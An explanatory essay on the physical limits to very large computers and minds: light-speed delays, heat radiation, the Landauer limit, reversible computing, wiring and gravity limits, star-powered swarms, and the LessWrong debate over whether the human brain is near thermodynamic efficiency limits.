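Some writers conclude that the speed of light makes Jupiter brains impossible or pointless. A commenter under *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wrote that Jupiter brains "are ruled out by physics". The commenter argued that larger systems transmit less efficiently, struggle to radiate their heat and waste vast amounts of time on delays, so a computer ten billion times smaller than a planet would probably be better. The post itself assumes that latency and bandwidth will favour a community of small AIs over one large one.

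Another participant answered that the delay hardly matters because light crosses the Earth in 22 milliseconds. (Light takes 42 milliseconds to cross the Earth's diameter and 21 to cover its radius.) Someone replied that this assumes a human pace of thought. The same delay would seem very long to a mind thousands or millions of times faster.

Sandberg estimates that a mind running at human speed can be up to 30,000 kilometres wide. The maximum width shrinks in proportion to the speed-up, to 30 metres for a mind a million times as fast as a person and 3 centimetres for one a billion times as fast.

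Another LessWrong post, *subjective relativity time dilation and divergence*, argues that a mind sped up a billion times would have to fit its core into a desktop computer's case. Light travels 3 millimetres per cycle at 100 gigahertz, not the 3 centimetres given in the post, so the mind would have to be even smaller. Several commenters objected that a fast mind could wait for distant signals or choose to run more slowly.

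Keith Henson, to whom Sandberg once traced the idea of the Jupiter brain, also favoured small sizes. In *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* he predicts that human minds running on computers would compete to think faster, until they ran perhaps a million times as fast as now. If a message and its reply may take no more than two seconds of experienced time, a community running at that speed must fit into a sphere 300 metres across. The sphere would hold about 28 million minds the size of a coffee cup, packed in a single layer over its surface at 100 to the square metre. At 20 kilowatts each, they would use more than 500 gigawatts, so Henson puts them in the deep ocean, where a litre of cold water per second could cool each one. Each further tenfold increase in speed would cut the population a hundredfold.

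Henson's limit applies to a society whose members want to talk as people do on the telephone. It depends on his forecast that nearly everyone would choose thinking faster over keeping company with others. One reader replied that a faster mind might instead manage a thousand times as many projects at once.

Competition gives a stronger reason to stay small. Takahashi (2018), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, notes that the distance between an agent's main computing elements limits how quickly it can respond as a whole, which matters if its rivals are quicker. The agent could place copies of itself near distant events, but the copies would then have to agree with one another, and theorems about distributed computing show that there are limits to how fast they can reliably do so. A planet-sized mind might therefore lose to smaller ones in contests that depend on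 reaction time, but the delay would not handicap it in work that depends on memory or total computation.

### How heat limits size

A computer turns nearly all the energy it uses into heat. In a sphere that produces *P* watts in every cubic metre, total heat grows with the cube of the radius, while the surface it escapes through grows only with the square. A surface at temperature *T* can radiate up to σ*T*⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The temperature holds steady when

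(4/3)π*R*³*P* = 4π*R*²σ*T*⁴, so *R* = 3σ*T*⁴/*P*.

*Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* calculates this for a temperature of 3,600 kelvin, roughly where molecular matter melts. The table adds two cooler surfaces. Kelvin temperatures are measured from absolute zero, and 300 kelvin is the temperature of a warm room. Quantum dot logic is a proposed type of circuit that represents bits by the positions of single electrons.

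| Heat produced | Largest radius at 3,600 K | At 1,000 K | At 300 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor, 100 watts per cubic centimetre | 29 centimetres | 1.7 millimetres | 0.014 millimetres |
| Quantum dot logic, 62 kilowatts per cubic metre | 460 metres | 2.8 metres | 2.2 centimetres |
| Human brain, 14 kilowatts per cubic metre | 2 kilometres | 12 metres | 9.6 centimetres |
| 1 watt per cubic metre | 29,000 kilometres | 170 kilometres | 1.4 kilometres |

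The column for 3,600 kelvin is very generous, since a machine that hot would be about to melt. In 1999 Sandberg used a ceiling of 1,000 kelvin and noted that simulated molecular gears might begin to fail at 600. The maximum radius grows with the fourth power of temperature, so a machine that tolerates twice the temperature can have 16 times the radius and 4,096 times the volume.

At room temperature and the brain's power density, a sphere cooled only by radiation can have a radius of at most 9.6 centimetres. A sphere with the volume of a human brain has a radius of about 7 centimetres, so our brains could not be much larger if they cooled this way. Blood carries the heat away instead, and pumps and radiators can do the same for a computer. The formula assumes no cooling system and a spherical shape, which Sandberg calls the worst possible.

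### The Landauer limit and reversible computing

Better engineering can lower *P*, but for ordinary computing the Landauer limit sets a minimum. This limit is the least energy that must become heat when a machine erases one bit. It equals *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvin the limit is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and at 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of empty space, it is a hundredth of that. Takahashi put the energy of one switching operation in a modern computer at about 10⁻¹⁷ joules, some 3,500 times the room-temperature limit. Researchers disagree more about how close the brain comes to the limit.

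The limit follows from the laws of mechanics. Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains that two different states of a closed physical system cannot turn into the same state. When a computer resets a bit to zero, the information about whether it had been a zero or a one must therefore go either into another bit or into the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

Even at this minimum, fast and dense machines overheat. Sandberg considered a molecular computer that stores 10¹² bits in each cubic centimetre and erases each of them 10¹⁵ times a second. At room temperature it would give off 2.8 million watts per cubic centimetre and vaporise.

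A computer could get round the limit because only some operations erase information. Rolf Landauer showed that an operation such as NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, need not produce heat, since its input can always be worked out from its output. This corrected the mathematician John von Neumann, who had suspected that every logical operation must produce heat. An AND gate does lose information. It returns 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs.

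In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can be done in reversible steps. One suitable building block, the Toffoli gate, takes three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Because the first two bits are unchanged, no information is lost. Computing reversibly takes some extra memory and time.

A reversible computer would still produce some heat. It has to correct errors, and correction is irreversible because it turns many wrong states into one right one. It also takes in unpredictable information from outside, which it can't always undo, and it needs repairs. Sandberg expected the heat from these processes to be modest, though the amount depends on the error rate. In one of his examples, a machine holds 10¹⁸ bits per cubic metre, and cosmic rays or faults spoil one bit in a million each second.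 By his formula, the best working temperature is then about 480 kelvin, and the machine could be far larger than any planet if heat from error correction were the only limit. But he also quotes an estimate that molecular memory could hold 5 × 10²¹ bits per cubic centimetre. At that density and the same error rate, the largest radius is about 300 metres.

Slowing down also helps, because nearly reversible circuits waste less energy when they change state more slowly. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* assumes that heat output falls with the square of the speed. At about 3% of full speed, quantum dot logic would then give off a thousandth of the heat, and the largest sphere at 3,600 kelvin would grow from 460 metres in radius to 460 kilometres. It would have a billion times the volume and do 32 million times as much computing in total, although each part would run at 1/32 of full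 speed.

The slower machine would be less unified. Its longer cycle lets a group of parts that stays in step be 32 times as wide, but the whole body is 1,000 times as wide, so it holds about 32,000 times as many such groups. By this calculation, the most efficient way to get more computing out of a large body also divides it into more pieces that cannot act together at every step.

### Cooling pipes and wiring

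Pumped coolant allows a larger machine at ordinary temperatures, but the pipes take up space. Heat from the interior has to pass through every layer further out, so the outer layers need more pipe. The post's example is a sphere of quantum dot logic one kilometre in radius, in which each square metre of pipe opening carries away 100 kilowatts. The post's formula leaves about 20 million cubic metres for computing, or half of one per cent of the sphere. The post gives 7.7 million, which does not match the formula. At 3% speed the computing share rises to 86%, but the share falls back to half of one per cent if the slow machine grows to 1,000 kilometres in radius.

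Wiring is an even greater constraint. If every component had its own wire to every other, the number of wires would grow with the sixth power of the radius, so Sandberg looked for a design with far fewer. His example, "Zeus", is a diamond sphere with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. Its processing nodes are 0.3 millimetres wide, small enough for light to cross one in a picosecond cycle. Each node has about 100 links. One link in a hundred goes to a distant part of the sphere, and the rest go to neighbours. A message can still get from any node to any other in a few hops.

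Because two nodes share each link, this works out at one long link for every two nodes. A long link is a tenth of a micrometre wide and averages 12,000 kilometres in length, so its average volume is 120 cubic millimetres, over 4,000 times that of a node. The links therefore take up about 2,200 times as much room as the nodes. Zeus is over 99.9% connections by volume, and its processors form a layer 1,350 metres thick on the surface, much as the cortex covers the brain's long fibres.

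In this design, the ratio of wiring to nodes grows in proportion to the radius. Wiring and nodes would take up equal space in a sphere about 4 kilometres in radius, and a much larger sphere would be mostly wiring. The result depends on the assumed thickness of the links and the share of long ones. A machine whose parts seldom communicated would need much less wiring, but it would be a poorer candidate for a single mind.

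Zeus also has very little power available for its size. It is heavier than the Earth, but to stay at 4 kelvin it can radiate only about 10 gigawatts, roughly the output of ten large power stations. That is enough for 2.6 × 10³² bit erasures a second. The same limit applies to communication between nodes. Sandberg counts 5 × 10³⁷ nodes, about a billion times too many for the volumes he gives, which have room for 5 × 10²⁸. Even with the lower number, if every bit sent across a link used the minimum signal energy, *kT*, and none of it could be recovered, each link could carry only about 70 bits a second. Sandberg expected the machine to recover most of this energy, and the design depends on its doing so.

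### How large a solid body can be

Gravity also limits a machine's size. The pressure at the centre of a uniform sphere is 2π*G*ρ²*R*²/3, where *G* is the gravitational constant, ρ the density and *R* the radius. Sandberg estimated the pressure that diamond can bear by dividing the energy of one carbon bond, 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, by the cube of its length, 154 picometres (trillionths of a metre). This gives about 164 billion pascals, or 1.6 million times atmospheric pressure. The central pressure of a diamond sphere reaches that value at a radius of about 9,760 kilometres, roughly one and a half times the Earth's.

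This is a rough estimate for an idealised crystal, but other solids have bonds of similar strength, so a different material would not change the scale much. Halving the structure's density doubles its maximum radius and quadruples its maximum mass. A sphere the size of Jupiter would need about a seventh of diamond's density, and would have a little over a third of Jupiter's mass.

Sandberg suggests that designers could also support a larger body by spinning it, giving its parts electric charges so that they repel one another, or holding up its layers with circulating streams of magnetic pellets. He calls these "Rube Goldberg solutions" (absurdly complicated ones) and sees no physical limit to the size of a well-balanced structure. The simplest way to avoid the problem is to build a swarm of separate computers in orbit, but this makes delays longer.

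### Computers around a star

A swarm around a star could use all of the star's light. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) estimates that such a swarm around the Sun, at about 290 kelvin and 90% efficiency, could perform roughly 10⁴⁷ irreversible bit operations a second at the Landauer limit. That is hundreds of trillions of times as many erasures a second as Zeus could perform.

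Bradbury meant each shell of the Matrioshka brain to run on the waste heat of the one inside it, so that the same star would power more computing. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, finds that nesting brings little or no advantage. All the energy that enters a shell must leave it as heat, since computing does not use energy up. The number of erasures is limited by the entropy, or disorder, that the outermost surface can radiate into space, and erasures in the inner shells count toward that limit.

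For one shell of radius *R* around a star of radius *R*⁎, the number of operations per second is proportional to √(*R*/*R*⁎) − 1. A shell four times as wide as the Earth's orbit would do only about twice as much computing as an equally thick shell at the Earth's distance, but would need 16 times the material. Wright concludes that builders with limited matter should generally make the shell small and hot. Assuming unlimited material, Sandberg had found that the shell that erases the most bits would be cold, at 6 kelvin, and so large that light from the Sun would take 26 days to reach it.

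Both calculations assume irreversible computing, though Wright notes that a reversible machine would still have to get rid of the entropy its errors create. In either case, the swarm is poorly suited to running a single fast mind. Sandberg's version is at the Earth's distance from the Sun, and a signal between two distant nodes takes 11 minutes on average. With picosecond cycles, the delay ratio is nearly 10¹⁵.

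### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

Lloyd asked how fast a computer could run if only the laws of physics limited it. He imagined an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy *E* needs at least πħ/2*E* to move from one state to a clearly different one, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. It can therefore perform at most 2*E*/πħ operations per second. If all the laptop's mass counts as available energy (*E* = *mc*²), the limit is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

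The total number of operations per second is the same whether the designer spreads the energy across many slow gates running in parallel or concentrates it in a few fast gates running in series. Memory has a separate limit, set by the number of states that the matter and energy in the litre can take. Lloyd puts this limit at about 2 × 10³¹ bits.

By Lloyd's figures, the laptop's delay ratio is about 10¹⁰ if one cycle is the time a bit takes to flip. Even the fastest possible one-litre computer would therefore be highly parallel, with its parts running many cycles between messages from one another. The ratio would fall below 1 only if the kilogram collapsed into a black hole with a radius of about 10⁻²⁷ metres. The number of operations per second would stay the same, but the memory would shrink to 4 × 10¹⁶ bits.

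Nobody could build this laptop with any known technology. Its memory would be a plasma at more than half a billion degrees. To keep from overheating, it could make no more than one error in 10¹⁰ operations, and even then it would have to take in and give off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the output of the Sun. Lloyd gives a lower figure for ordinary matter, estimating that a kilogram storing one bit on each atomic nucleus could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. Getting data in and out would be slow, however. Reading a memory of 10²³ bits at a trillion bits per second would take over 3,000 years.

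Physical limits show what no computer can exceed, but Lloyd writes that there is "no guarantee that these limits will ever be attained", however ingenious the designers. Performing that many operations also doesn't amount to thinking. A kilogram of matter that flipped its bits at random 10⁴⁰ times a second would reach the limit without computing anything useful. Sandberg also left out the limits of software, such as problems that no program can solve, the difficulty of learning and the unreliability of very large programs, and warned that these might be harder barriers than physics.

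### How much room is left

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, tries to include software in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025). It measures progress in "effective compute", which counts better software as if it were more hardware. A new method that achieves the same result with a tenth of the computation raises effective compute tenfold.

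| Source of improvement | Room left, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Software | about 12 |
| Chip technology | about 6 |
| Chip production, with energy captured on Earth | about 5 |
| Chip production, with all the Sun's energy | about 14 |
| Total | about 23 to 32 |

The software figure starts from the assumption that a person uses 10²⁴ FLOPs in a lifetime of learning. Forethought expected GPT-6, then a future OpenAI model, to need 10²⁹ FLOPs for training. If each of the model's FLOPs contributes as much to learning as one of the brain's, people learn 100,000 times as efficiently, which suggests at least five orders of magnitude of possible improvement. Forethought adds four to ten more because people spend little of their lives in focused study and because evolution is unlikely to have found the best learning method. The resulting range is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint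 of 12.

Forethought starts from today's chip efficiency of 10¹³ FLOPs per joule. At room temperature, the Landauer limit allows 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule, or 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs at 10 erasures per FLOP. This is about 6.5 orders of magnitude above today's efficiency, and present chip technology could deliver about two of them. Reversible computing might go further. For chip production, Forethought assumes that AI's share of the world's electricity could grow a hundredfold from 0.1–0.3%, that solar power on Earth could raise energy capture about 3,000-fold, and that solar collectors in space could multiply it by another billion.

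The chip estimate is the firmest of the three because it rests on a physical law and a measured starting point. The number of erasures per FLOP is a guess, but a formula that Takahashi considers more realistic gives 24 for 8-bit numbers instead of 10, which lowers the estimate by less than half an order of magnitude. The software estimate is much weaker. A lifetime total of 10²⁴ FLOPs corresponds to about 10¹⁵ per second for 30 years, but estimates of the brain's computing rate range over several orders of magnitude. Using Bostrom's 1998 figure of 10¹⁷ would remove two of the 12 orders of magnitude. The further four to ten come from a judgement, untested by experiment, about how much better than a brain a learning system could be. Forethought calls its work a rough research note and leaves aside regulation and diminishing returns, either of which could stop progress much earlier.

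The totals also measure all the world's effective computing, not the size of one mind. Making more chips raises total throughput, which could be used by a single system or divided among trillions of separate ones. The higher total exceeds the lower by nine orders of magnitude entirely because of energy collected in space. The machines collecting it would be spread so widely around the Sun that signals between them would take minutes. Better software and chips, by contrast, could make a machine of fixed size more capable without lengthening its delays.

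## Energy estimates: how close the brain is to the limit

If the human brain already gets nearly as much computing out of its 20 watts as physics allows, machines can't be much more energy-efficient. If it falls far short of that limit, future hardware could do the same work with far less power. Finding out which is true requires knowing how much computing the brain does, and estimates differ by many orders of magnitude.

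### Estimates of the brain's computing rate

*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith 2020), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, draws on consultations with more than 30 experts about how many FLOP/s would be enough to do everything the brain can do, given the right software. Carlsmith compares the task to working out how many bricks a bridge needs when the only existing bridge is made of steel. Studying the steel bridge might show that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not that fewer would fail.

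Carlsmith relies most on a method that adds up the computation done by neurons and synapses. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and 0.1 to 1 spikes per neuron each second, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes reach synapses every second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOPs for the effect of each one, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He also allows 100 to a million FLOP/s per neuron for determining whether it fires, which gives the same range across all neurons. Learning probably fits within that range, and he guesses that other kinds of signalling, many of them slower or less precise, add little.

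A second method estimates the computation needed to imitate one part of the brain, then scales it up to the whole. Moravec estimated that matching the retina's detection of edges and motion takes a billion calculations a second. This scales up to between 10¹² and 10¹⁵ for the whole brain, depending on whether one scales by mass, neurons, synapses or something else. But the retina does more than this, and neural networks that predict its output more fully use 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which scales up to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰. Carlsmith also tried the visual cortex, using a network that classifies ten images a second with 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. He had to guess how much of the cortex does comparable work and how much bigger the network must be to match people, and his estimates for the whole brain ranged from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷.

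The research group AI Impacts instead compared communication in the brain and in supercomputers. It estimated how many times per second signals cross connections in the brain, then multiplied by 500 to 600 FLOP/s, the computing power supercomputers typically have for each such crossing they can make per second. The result was 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough for the task, and puts the chance that it needs more than 10²¹ at under 10%. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows which biological details matter. Researchers can't yet reliably measure how a neuron turns its inputs into outputs in a behaving animal. Extrapolating from one large neural network trained to reproduce a single neuron's behaviour could give about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the brain. According to *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near*, Tim Dettmers also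 arrives at 10²¹ and thinks that is too low.

Counting smaller events gives larger numbers. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) treats each movement of a proton in a neuron's membrane channels as a logical operation. By that count, the cortex alone could perform 1.2 × 10²¹ operations a second. These operations are not FLOPs, and the calculation assumes that each movement does useful work at the lowest energy physics allows.

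In 2026, Jinxuan Ma and Wanlin Guo published a model in which groups of neurons store and process information in shared electrical patterns. Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Achieves 79% Energy Efficiency* reports that they used theory and simulation to estimate the brain's maximum computing rate at 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and its energy use at 1.26 times the Landauer limit, the least heat a computer must give off to erase a bit.

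The table shows how much the choice of computing rate matters. For each rate, it compares 20 watts divided by that rate with the Landauer limit at body temperature, 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

| Assumed computing rate of the brain | Energy per FLOP | Multiple of the limit for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s (low end of Carlsmith's main range) | 2 × 10⁻¹² joules | 670 million |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (Carlsmith's best guess) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules | 6.7 million |
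| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (high end of the range) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules | 67,000 |
| 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (Ma and Guo) | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules | 1,080 |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s (Dettmers) | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules | 6.7 |

Forethought assumes ten bit erasures per FLOP. At that ratio, Carlsmith's best guess for the brain's computing rate implies that the brain uses nearly six orders of magnitude more energy than the limit. Dettmers's rate implies that it uses less than the limit, which is impossible for a computer that erases bits. Ma and Guo's two results are consistent only if each FLOP corresponds to about 860 erasures, or if most of the brain's power is used for something other than erasing bits.

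Carlsmith used the same reasoning to estimate an upper limit. Twenty watts is enough power for about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second, or about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s with current designs for digital multipliers. He doesn't treat this as a strict bound on the FLOP/s needed to match the brain, because the brain might not rely on operations that erase bits.

### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

In the LessWrong post *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell argues that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the energy limit for a computer of its size. He contrasts this with the gap of six orders of magnitude that he attributes to Yudkowsky.

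Cannell thinks the difference matters for how suddenly AI could overtake people. If the brain is six orders of magnitude short of the limit, hardware could keep improving for perhaps two decades at recent rates after matching it, and AI researchers might make those improvements much faster. If the brain is near the limit, engineers will have made most of the possible improvements by the time they match it. Cannell also expects efficient AI hardware to end up resembling a brain.

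He compares the brain with a practical minimum rather than the bare Landauer limit. He works out this minimum from the energy needed to keep bits reliable, multiply numbers and send signals along wires.

### The cost of a reliable bit

At room temperature the Landauer limit is about 0.018 electronvolts (eV), where one eV is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Cannell points out that a bit held with so little energy is nearly useless, because random thermal motion flips it about half the time. By his figures, the error rate is 1% at 0.1 eV and about one in 10²⁵ at 1 eV. At the 1 eV rate, a chip with 10¹⁰ transistors, each switching a billion times a second, would make one error every 12 days. He therefore takes 1 eV, some 56 times the Landauer limit, as the energy needed for a reliable bit. Under the standard formula for thermal errors, e^(−*E*/*kT*), the same reliability takes about 1.5 eV.

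In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, the LessWrong user DaemonicSigil replied that a reliable bit does need a high energy barrier, but the computer doesn't have to turn all that energy into heat when it erases the bit. In principle, a circuit can recover and reuse most of it, losing only the Landauer minimum. Cannell answered that conventional chips lose the whole amount, as brains do, but this describes how engineers build computers now and doesn't contradict DaemonicSigil's claim about what physics permits.

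### Synapses as multipliers

Cannell treats a synapse as an analogue device that multiplies an incoming signal by the strength of the connection and represents the result by the number of charged particles that move. This number varies randomly, so greater precision requires more particles. Cannell estimates that precision equivalent to 8 bits requires about 100,000. At a little under 0.1 eV per particle, one multiplication uses around 6,000 eV. He assumes 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses that each act once every two seconds, so the brain would need at least 0.1 watts for multiplication. A higher estimate of the operations per synapse raises this to 1 watt.

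The choice of 8 bits greatly affects the estimate, because each extra bit in Cannell's model takes about four times as many particles. A 5-bit synapse would need only a 64th of the energy of an 8-bit one. Cannell bases his choice partly on artificial neural networks, which seem to need 5 to 8 bits per connection to learn well. But he also cites measurements of synapses in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, that average about 5 bits. He argues that the most precise synapses dominate the total, even if most are much less precise.

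Yudkowsky objected in the comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* that he could not see how signaling across a synapse could be within even three orders of magnitude of the limit. When a spike reaches a synapse, about 10,000 molecules carry it across and thousands of ions flow through membranes, and the cells must then pump them all back. Cannell answered that a synapse also stores the strength of its connection and adjusts it during learning, which takes more precision than passing on a single bit. Yudkowsky was not persuaded that any of this required 10,000-fold redundancy.

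DaemonicSigil objected that a computer could multiply digitally. Two 8-bit numbers contain 16 bits, so multiplying them and discarding the originals need not take more than 0.32 eV, nearly 20,000 times less than Cannell's figure. No existing multiplier is that efficient. However, Carlsmith's figures for current designs imply roughly 700 erasures per FLOP, which would take only 700 eV even at 1 eV each. Cannell replies that a digital multiplier also contains a lot of wire, and he estimates that digital circuits start to outperform analogue ones at around 8 bits. Which of them is right therefore depends largely on how much energy the wires use.

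### The cost of wires

Cannell models a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, roughly the wavelength of an electron with 1 eV of energy. Moving a bit from one tile to the next takes as much energy as any other operation on a bit. At 1 eV per nanometre, sending a bit one millimetre takes about 160 femtojoules (fJ, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules), which Cannell rounds to 100. With bits of 0.1 eV and elaborate error correction, it takes around 10 fJ. Real chip wires use between 10 and 100 fJ per bit per millimetre, and he takes this match as strong support for the model.

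Cannell then applies the model to the brain. If its wires carry 10 bits a second on average, they need about 1 watt, which implies a million kilometres of nerve fibre. The multiplications need another watt. He puts the brain's actual consumption at 10 watts, which is at most about ten times his minimum.

The tile model drew the most criticism, because thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit. DaemonicSigil's example is a hard disk that drifts through space and carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell accepts that light and superconducting wires can send signals with very little loss, but thinks neither is practical for the short connections inside a chip. The wavelength of light is about a thousand times that of the electrons, so optical parts are too bulky.

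Steven Byrnes, who has a doctorate in physics, agreed that light would not replace most on-chip wiring soon. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, he disputed the claim about ordinary wires. A wire stores charge, and a chip loses energy each time it charges the wire to signal a new bit. If the bit changes half the time, the average loss is

*E* = ½*CV*²,

where *C* is the wire's capacitance, the charge it stores per volt, and *V* is the voltage. Byrnes assumes a capacitance of about 89 femtofarads per millimetre, somewhat better than chipmakers achieve now. At half a volt, the loss is 11 fJ per bit per millimetre. Ordinary wire formulas thus explain the measured values without any tiles.

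Chips could lose much less energy in their wires by sending signals at a lower voltage. A normal transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal of 0.7 millivolts would stand out from the thermal noise on a wire. Chips use the higher voltage for both switching and signaling because it is simpler. Since the loss grows with the square of the voltage, sending signals at 0.7 millivolts would cut it by a factor of about 500,000. Such a chip would need either a tiny voltage converter at each transistor or a new kind of switch, such as a microscopic mechanical relay. Researchers have built laboratory versions of some of these, but Byrnes does not expect them in commercial chips soon.

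He also rejects the idea that a wire copies a bit from tile to tile. In his example, the wire is a tenth of a millimetre long, and the voltage at one end takes a tenth of a nanosecond to rise. A signal crosses the wire in under a picosecond, so the voltage rises at almost the same time everywhere along it. Neighbouring tiles never hold different bits, so nothing has to be erased along the way.

Cannell's best evidence for his model, which appears in the comments under *Brain Efficiency*, is that it gives the same capacitance, 130 femtofarads per millimetre, as a rough calculation from the geometry of a wire and its insulation. He thought this could hardly be chance. Byrnes calls it a coincidence, but a less remarkable one than it seems, because estimates built from the same few physical constants often come out close together. Applying the model to a very different wire would test it better.

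### The coaxial cable

Ege Erdil, another participant, suggested testing the limit on a real cable, and spxtr, a physicist who works in nanoelectronics, did the calculation for a rigid coaxial cable 100 metres long.

The sender puts in 1 watt of signal at 5 gigahertz. The cable's rated loss is 10.9 decibels, so 81 milliwatts arrive and 919 milliwatts turn into heat. (spxtr gives 94 and 906, a slip that barely affects the result.) The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the greatest number of bits per second that such a cable can carry:

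*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*).

In this formula *C* is the capacity in bits per second, *B* the range of frequencies available, *S* the power received and *N* the power of the noise. With 5 gigahertz available and thermal noise at 100 °C, *N* is 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹ watts and the capacity is 158 billion bits per second. Each bit therefore loses 5.8 trillionths of a joule over the whole length, or 0.06 fJ per millimetre. spxtr's rounded figure is 0.05, and Cannell's lower bound of 10 is about 170 times the 0.06 calculated here.

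No existing receiver could reach that capacity, since it would have to tell apart about 56,000 voltage levels ten billion times a second. But the objection to Cannell doesn't depend on reaching it. Sending plain zeros and ones at ten billion bits a second would lose 0.9 fJ per millimetre, less than a tenth of his bound. A weaker signal would lose even less, because the heat falls in proportion to the power while the capacity falls much more slowly.

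Circuit boards provide another check. Signal Integrity Journal's *How Interconnects Work* puts the power for a typical 1-volt copper link at 10 to 20 milliwatts. At 112 billion bits a second, 20 milliwatts is about 180 fJ per bit for the whole link. If 10 fJ per millimetre were the minimum, no such link could be longer than 18 millimetres.

The coaxial cable example shows that the energy per millimetre depends on the wire and the signal, as Byrnes's formula implies. It does not show that chipmakers can match the cable, because a chip's wires are far thinner, have far more resistance and sit much closer together. spxtr attributes the 10 to 100 fJ in real chips to a wide range of engineering constraints.

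### Conventional computers and the prize

Cannell replied to DaemonicSigil that he had meant his limit to apply only to conventional irreversible computers, the kind people know how to build. He counts the brain among them. A critic complained that "near thermodynamic efficiency limits" suggests a much stronger claim, and Cannell agreed that he should at least say "limits for conventional computation".

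With that qualification, reversible computers no longer count against him. He doubts that they will ever be practical at room temperature and notes that hardly anyone works on them. That neglect may partly explain their slow progress. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), Frank, who has worked on reversible computing for years, estimates that it has received tens of millions of dollars over several decades, compared with trillions for ordinary computing. The cable example still counts against him, however, because a copper cable is a conventional wire.

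Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel had offered the prize in 2023 for careful checks of Cannell's technical claims. He announced the results that July in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*. Erdil, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Byrnes each won $150, some of it paid by Cannell. Gietelink Oldenziel, who called himself a layman, judged the entries on whether they made new and substantial technical arguments, so winning didn't mean an entrant was right. He had been sympathetic to Cannell's view and had given a talk on it, but the debate made him "much more skeptical". He now thinks the tile model is probably invalid, though he still finds much of what Cannell says about the trade-offs in designing brains and computers sensible and important.

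### What brains spend on communication

Energy audits of the brain support Cannell's emphasis on wiring. In *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, Levy and Calvert (2020) estimated that the cortex uses 0.2 watts for computation and over 20 times as much for long-distance communication. The version they published in 2021, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication. They calculated these figures from the anatomy and chemistry of neurons, and the results depend on which processes count as computing.

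The audits put the brain's energy use far above the Landauer limit. Levy and Calvert estimate that a cortical neuron handles about 7 bits a second. If the cortex has 19 billion neurons, as Lennie estimates, and they use a total of 0.2 watts for computation, then each bit uses about 500 million times the limit, not counting the energy used for communication.

An earlier calculation for a single cell gives a similar result. *Neural Computation at the Thermal Limit* (Levy, Berger and Fleidervish, 2014) calculates that a neuron needs about 2.7 × 10⁻¹³ joules to raise its voltage by the 16 millivolts that make it fire. If each spike carries 6 bits, each bit takes 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, about 16 million times the limit. Allowing for inhibition and leaked charge makes the energy per bit about a hundred times higher. Measurements of the blowfly visual system, cited in *Brain activity and cognition*,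 gave 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per bit, almost the same as the estimate without these allowances.

Levy and colleagues nevertheless argue that one part of the process is close to optimal. About 5,000 inputs together raise the neuron's voltage by 16 millivolts, an average of 3.2 microvolts each, and random thermal noise is 3.8 microvolts. The average input is therefore about as small as it can be without being lost in the noise. They define computation narrowly, as adding up these inputs at the point where the spike starts, and attribute 99.998% of the cell's energy use to communication. By that definition, the brain could compute near the limit while using millions of times the minimum energy overall.

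Two physicists whom Carlsmith consulted expected the brain to be far from the limit. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel says the brain's computing is very unlikely to be anywhere near the limit. He points out that the nerves that tell a leg to kick burn far more energy than the message requires, partly because a large and complicated system needs redundancy. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert likewise says that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along an axon. He adds that some biological processes, such as building proteins, are very efficient.

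### What chips spend on communication

Computer chips also use much more energy to move data than to do arithmetic. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, adding two 32-bit numbers may take about 20 fJ, while fetching them from memory can take 1.3 million fJ, roughly 64,000 times as much.

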